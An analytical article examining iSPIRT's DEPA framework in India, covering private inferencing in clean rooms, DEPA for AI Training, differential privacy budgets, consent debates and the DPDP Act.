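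At IIM Bangalore, a professor recommended in a 2026 keynote that India use DEPA and the Account Aggregators to move encrypted inferences between institutions. A research centre there was more guarded, and called it a challenge to back these consent frameworks with technical systems that are "genuinely trustworthy". An outside audit of the bank's deployment would help show whether it meets that standard, but iSPIRT mentions none.

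### What the answer reveals

The clean room in the first deployment controls what the bank can do with the fintech company's data, but not what the fintech company does with the bank's answer. Each "yes" reveals that a particular person banks there, and the fintech company can store that fact, combine it with others or use it for marketing. The answer can therefore still be misused after it is shared, which is the problem iSPIRT began with, although one word reveals far less than a set of bank statements.

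Someone with a stolen list of phone and tax numbers, and access to the fintech company's systems, could also run the whole list through the clean room and learn which people are the bank's customers. That would help fraudsters who impersonate banks. Capping the number of checks would limit the damage, as would requiring the customer's signed consent with each check. iSPIRT says that consent governs the system, but its stated conditions for releasing a key concern only the code and the hardware. iSPIRT does not say whether the clean room verifies that each customer agreed.

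More detailed outputs can leak more private information. If the trader's lender received a three-digit credit score, the last digit could take ten values, enough to encode three yes-or-no facts about her while barely changing the score. A model designed to leak data could use that digit to encode whether she gambles, pays for medical treatment or owes money to a rival lender. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about any one person, so it helps little when the result is meant to describe one person. The remaining defences are to limit outputs to coarse results, such as "approve" or "decline", and to inspect the model.

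Lenders also have reasons to prefer the old arrangement, since they must keep many records by law and may need the trader's statements to explain a refusal or improve their models. A lender can still use an Account Aggregator to request permission to store her data, so private inferencing will protect her only if lenders choose it or a regulator requires it.

### What the customer can check

In its later posts, iSPIRT calls private inferencing "DEPA with informed consent". The technology may make consent more meaningful, since the use of a person's data would more closely match what she agreed to, but it does not inform her of anything. The evidence from attestation goes to Samyog's key service, and the proof of proper use goes to the fintech company. iSPIRT describes no notice to the customer, no record she can consult and no way for her to challenge a wrong answer.

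iSPIRT has published the software, so an expert could look for flaws in it. To know that the bank was running that same software when it handled her details, the customer would also need the attestation report and a trusted list of fingerprints to compare it with. Few people would ever do this themselves, but a consumer group or a journalist could do it for them if Samyog published both.

Google Cloud's sample design for a similar service also aims to make it hard for the operator to link a request to a person or device, or to tell whether two requests came from the same person. iSPIRT makes no comparable promise about what a bank can infer from the timing and pattern of requests.

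The simplest improvement for a borrower like the trader would be to the aggregator's app, which already logs her consents. It could also list each computation on her data, with its purpose, the fingerprint of the code and the name of whoever received the result.

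## DEPA for AI Training: using data without asking each person

Private inferencing runs a finished model on one person's records, but training that model takes records from thousands of people. iSPIRT designed DEPA for AI Training to let companies train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies inside a clean room. Unlike the Account Aggregator network, it does not require each patient or customer to agree.

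### Sharma's case for India

Sharma made the economic case in *Open House on DPI for AI #4*, an iSPIRT post on digital public infrastructure (DPI) that he wrote with the volunteers Gaurav Aggarwal, Umakant Soni and Sunu Engineer. The post is undated, but its series began after the DPDP Act became law in August 2023, and the post was probably online by early 2025.

The post lists six things an AI industry needs: data, supportive regulation, talent, computing power, capital and a large market. The volunteers claim that India excels at all six, but later admit that capital and computing power "are clearly not our strong points". Their argument therefore rests mostly on data. In health, they write, India has "far more proprietary datasets than the US", locked inside the institutions that hold them. American technology companies get such data through deals with big hospital chains, and the volunteers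 want a shared system that would give small developers access too. They give no figures for the comparison with the US. A count would mean little anyway, because developers need scans that are digital, labelled by doctors and stored in compatible formats.

Another post in the series argues that Indian firms could compete with far richer ones because even a fairly small amount of local data can sharply cut the data and computing power a model needs to perform well. This is plausible for a specialised model that reads brain scans, and less so for a general-purpose language model. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*, an update on the software, lists fine-tuning of language models as a feature still to come.

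Sharma and the other volunteers also praise India for balancing "regulation for AI" with "regulation of AI". A companion post associates regulation of AI with the EU and the US, and describes it as sorting models by risk and making them pass tests. Regulation for AI would set standards and give developers an environment that handles much of the compliance for them. The post compares regulation of AI to drug approval, where companies with promising drugs run out of money during clinical trials. The comparison is awkward for a system meant for hospitals, because trials also stop promising drugs that turn out not to work.

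### Law for the outcome, software for the enforcement

iSPIRT calls its approach "techno-legal", and set it out in two posts in September 2025, the first of them iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. The law would state an outcome, for instance that AI training must preserve privacy. Developers would choose the technique, and regular measurements and audits would check whether it works. Legislators would not have to rewrite the law each time the technology changed. iSPIRT adds a practical argument: India lacks the judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people, so software has to do most of the enforcing.

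The posts respond to Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who writes the newsletter *Ex Machina*. In January 2024, *Ex Machina* argued that techno-legal rules should leave a "zone of mischief", enough flexibility for people to innovate. A year later, according to iSPIRT, Matthan doubted that technical records could establish who is liable when an AI system does harm. iSPIRT replied that the records would give courts tamper-proof evidence of who did what and when, though they would not establish blame by themselves. This claim is more modest and more plausible than iSPIRT's slogan, "architecture enforces what law requires".

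iSPIRT also concedes that current technology may be unable to enforce purpose limits or data minimisation in AI beforehand. It hopes to detect violations afterwards, which would still leave courts and auditors with a great deal to do. And an outcome such as "preserve privacy" is too vague for software to enforce until someone puts a number on it.

### The draft Handbook

On 30 October 2026 S. Krishnan, the most senior official in the electronics and IT ministry, launched a draft *DEPA for AI Training Handbook* in Bengaluru. iSPIRT helped prepare it, as it had helped with NITI Aayog's draft six years earlier. Business Standard lists Sharma among the speakers at the launch but does not quote him.

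The Handbook repeats the claim that India is rich in data it cannot use, and calls the problem a "Data Deadlock". It attributes this to privacy risks, risks to the institutions that hold the data, a lack of trusted systems for sharing, and the fact that institutions often have more to lose than to gain by sharing. It argues that removing names and ID numbers would not solve the problem, because people can often still work out whose records they are, and the data become less useful.

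### A tumour model in six steps

Suppose three hospitals hold brain scans, and a start-up wants to train a model that outlines tumours on them. In iSPIRT's design, the project would run roughly as follows:

1. Each hospital strips names and ID numbers from its scans and lists the dataset on an exchange, with a card describing the contents.
2. The hospitals and the start-up sign an electronic contract, a machine-readable agreement that software can enforce. It sets the purpose, the limit on privacy loss and the payments.
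3. The hospitals upload encrypted scans to a clean room, which can unlock them only after attestation and a check that everyone has met the contract's conditions.
4. Software combines the scans and trains the model, adding random noise to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient.
5. The model leaves the clean room in a form that only the start-up can decrypt. The scans do not leave.
6. An audit record keeps the dataset cards, the signatures, the attestation results and the amount of privacy loss.

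iSPIRT sums this up as "data never changes hands", which is a little too strong, since encrypted copies do travel to the clean room. What the hospitals keep is control over when anyone can unlock them.

Software can also enforce the electronic contract only inside the clean room, where it can refuse to run unapproved code or stop the training at an agreed point. Once the start-up has decrypted the model, it could sell the model to an insurer that screens applicants, and the hospitals would have to sue for breach of contract.

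iSPIRT's software includes a demonstration of this very task, named after BraTS, a research challenge with its own shared collection of brain scans. The demonstration is useful for testing the software, but it does not test whether competing hospitals will agree on terms.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The noise in the fourth step provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. The definition is:

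Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is the full set of scans, and D′ is the same set without one patient's. M is the training process, and S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give a certain answer about her. ε (epsilon) limits how much her data can change the probability of a result in S. δ (delta), normally tiny, allows for the chance that this limit fails. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

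With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including her scans can raise the chance of a result from 1% to at most about 2.7%, because e is about 2.72. The software achieves this by limiting how much any one scan can change the model at each training step, then adding noise in proportion to that limit.

Every further use of the same scans adds to the loss. iSPIRT describes this as spending a "privacy budget", and no more training is allowed once the budget runs out. If each run has ε = 1, the simplest way of accounting is to add the values up:

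| Runs on the same scans | Total ε | Highest possible chance of a result that had a 1% chance without her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% |

More precise accounting gives a lower total privacy loss over many small steps, but the loss still grows. The hospitals would therefore need one budget for all the developers who use their scans, not a new one for each contract. iSPIRT's posts explain the budget but don't propose a size, even though a larger budget means less protection for patients. A hospital that earns money from each training run has a reason to choose a large budget.

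A patient's protection also depends on whether the software applies the privacy limit to each scan or to each patient. If it protects each scan at ε = 1 and a patient has three scans in the set, her protection weakens to ε = 3. If she has been to two of the hospitals, removing her name makes it harder to notice that both sets of scans are hers.

Noise reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a certain tumour. At ε = 1, the standard method typically changes the count by one or two, which is trivial for 10,000 patients but serious for five. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is ten times as large. Accuracy is even harder to preserve when training a model, because limiting each scan's influence reduces what the model can learn from the unusual scans that would help it recognise rare tumours. iSPIRT acknowledges the trade-off and suggests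 that other methods may suit some projects better, but it reports no accuracy figures for the tumour demonstration.

Differential privacy does not prevent every inference about a person. A lender might infer from a credit model that traders in one district often default, and could then charge a trader there more even if her records were never in the training data.

The audit record could expose what differential privacy is supposed to hide, which is whether a patient's scans were in the training set. iSPIRT proposes a log called the AI Chain, in which each entry depends mathematically on earlier ones, so that nobody can change an old entry without being detected. The log would link a person's ID to her data and to any consent artefact, and so would record that her scans were used. Being in a set of brain tumour scans is itself medical information. To limit this risk, iSPIRT proposes logging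 descriptions of the data rather than the data, giving each person a different ID for each service, and restricting access by law. These are sensible precautions, but the patient would still depend on whoever controls access to the log.

### Why iSPIRT would not ask each patient

AI training uses de-identified records in bulk. Two iSPIRT volunteers, Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada, write that clean rooms allow this while "eliminating the need for consent specifically for data sharing". They define privacy as people not being identifiable from the signals they produce. By that definition, noise and clean rooms can protect privacy without anyone's consent. But in the same post they write that respecting people's autonomy means letting them decide who gets their data and for what purpose, and neither noise nor clean rooms give people that choice.

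The volunteers give the example of three drug companies that have each run clinical trials for the same rare disease and want to train a model on all the results. The patients agreed to share data only with the company that ran their trial, and many are now impossible to contact. The volunteers present these facts as barriers that DEPA can overcome, but for a patient who would have objected to wider sharing, the limit on who could use her data was her own decision.

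iSPIRT defended its position at length in a reply to critics after the Handbook's launch. It quotes the 2020 draft's remark that consent could not be the only backstop. That draft, however, wanted other protections alongside consent, whereas AI training could use them in its place. The reply is also more careful than the earlier post, saying that consent should remain "where it is legally required".

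Part of the argument is that consent does not scale. This is convincing for old records, because patients treated years ago may have moved or died, and they get nothing for answering. Large numbers are not the main obstacle, since the Account Aggregator network, where a borrower who approves a request gets a loan decision in return, fulfilled 28 million new consents in August 2026 alone. A hospital could still ask new patients when they arrive.

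iSPIRT also points out that consent is "permission, not protection". Models can memorise parts of their training data, and attackers have extracted names, phone numbers and private medical discussions from models trained on data that users had agreed to supply. Differential privacy can reduce that danger and consent cannot. But this is a reason to add differential privacy, and nothing stops a hospital from using both.

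Withdrawing consent to AI training is harder than giving it. A bank can stop sending statements, but training spreads each record's influence across the whole model. iSPIRT says that nobody can reliably remove that influence without retraining from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. The hospitals' tumour model would cost far less to retrain than a large language model, and the difficulty of undoing training seems a reason to ask beforehand. iSPIRT could give a better answer based on differential privacy. With enough noise, the model would have come out much the same without the patient's data, so there is little to remove.

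iSPIRT's best evidence comes from a Canadian stroke registry and dates from 2004. Hospitals had to get each patient's opt-in consent before adding a de-identified record, and iSPIRT says participation collapsed. It reports that 6.9% of the patients who consented died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. A model trained only on the patients who consented would have had too few examples of the most dangerous strokes.

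That is a large bias, but some of it probably came from patients whom nobody could ask. People who die within days of a stroke, or who cannot speak, rarely sign forms, but that doesn't mean they refused. The figures are evidence against requiring a signature first, but much weaker evidence against an opt-out, which would keep the records of everyone who never answered. Since 2018, England has let patients opt out of the use of their confidential records for research and planning, an option iSPIRT's reply does not discuss. iSPIRT also fears that the poorest patients, like the sickest, would be missing from national models if rural clinics had to ask everyone, but clinics that keep paper records would be missing under any consent rule.

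### What the critics object to

iSPIRT does not name the critics it is answering, so their objections are known only from its reply. One is that DEPA for AI Training contains little that is new. Finland's Findata has given researchers access to health data since 2019, and Britain's National Health Service has its own secure data environments. In a project led by Penn Medicine in the US, 71 institutions trained a brain tumour model through federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own computers and shares only the changes.

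iSPIRT accepts that the parts are old, and replies that India's payment system did not invent QR codes either. The novelty, it says, is a common set of rules and contracts that any institution can use. By its account, the Penn Medicine partners spent years negotiating separate agreements. This is a good answer as far as it goes, because the three hospitals would face the same delay. But a standard format cannot settle who is liable if a patient's identity leaks, or who owns the model. The Account Aggregators took five years to launch even with the Reserve Bank behind them, and India's hospitals answer to no single regulator with that much power.

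The critics also say that the Handbook sidelines individuals, and that institutions and model builders capture the value. iSPIRT points to "data collaboratives", organisations that would recruit data providers, prepare datasets, manage contracts and distribute payments. It says these would give individuals bargaining power with AI companies. In an earlier description, however, Subramanian and Galada expect most collaboratives to be for-profit businesses that sign agreements with data providers and pay them, which in the tumour project means the hospitals. Subramanian and Galada don't mention a vote for patients or a right for them to leave.

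The system also doesn't require anyone to share the proceeds. iSPIRT says the system makes royalties, joint ownership and priority treatment for contributing communities technically possible, but doesn't impose a business model. Payments to individuals would be small. If the start-up paid a million dollars for scans from 100,000 patients, each would get ten dollars before the collaborative took its share. Cheaper scans at the contributing hospitals would probably be worth more to patients, but the contract would have to require them.

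iSPIRT's own favourite example of techno-legal regulation handles this better. It praises a music company that trains its models only on licensed songs and traces each output to the original artist, so that the artist can be paid. Musicians in that system have agreed to the use and share in the revenue. The patients in the tumour project might get neither.

### Training under the DPDP Act

Indian law does not clearly support training without consent. The DPDP Act regulates the processing of personal data, which includes using and combining data as well as passing them on, so it still applies to training when the scans stay inside a clean room. Mondaq's *From Principles to Practice*, which introduces a separate handbook for AI developers, names consent and legitimate use as two possible lawful grounds. Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, lists medical emergencies, state welfare, employment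 and legal obligations among the legitimate uses, and warns that such exceptions could leave the consent rule with little effect. None of these uses clearly covers a start-up training a tumour model.

The Act covers data about anyone who is still identifiable, and the Handbook warns that people may remain so after simple anonymisation. This weakens any argument by the hospitals that de-identified scans are no longer personal data. The hospitals might also rely on the Act's exemption for research and statistics, which applies if nobody uses the data for decisions about a particular person and the work meets government standards. It is unclear whether developing a commercial product counts as research.

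Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reports that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, has asked the government to exempt firms that use personal data solely to develop AI models. If the government agreed, developers would have less legal reason to use clean rooms and add noise, so the exemption could weaken DEPA as well as consent.

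### Pilots and the $500 billion

*India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the ministry plans pilots in finance and health care, followed by cross-border agreements and incentives for taking part. A health pilot could resolve much of the dispute over consent if the hospitals offered patients an opt-out and counted how many used it. The hospitals could also publish their value of ε and the model's accuracy with and without the noise.

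The Handbook claims that the framework could add $500 billion to India's GDP through AI by 2030, according to Business Standard. That is roughly a tenth of the country's current annual output. The wording does not specify whether the sum is annual or cumulative, or how much of it would come from AI that companies would have built anyway. The estimate cannot be based on results from the framework, because the pilots have not yet taken place. The Handbook also repeats the estimate of small firms' unmet credit needs that NITI Aayog used in 2020. That figure predates the Account Aggregator network, so it cannot show how much of the need DEPA has met since.
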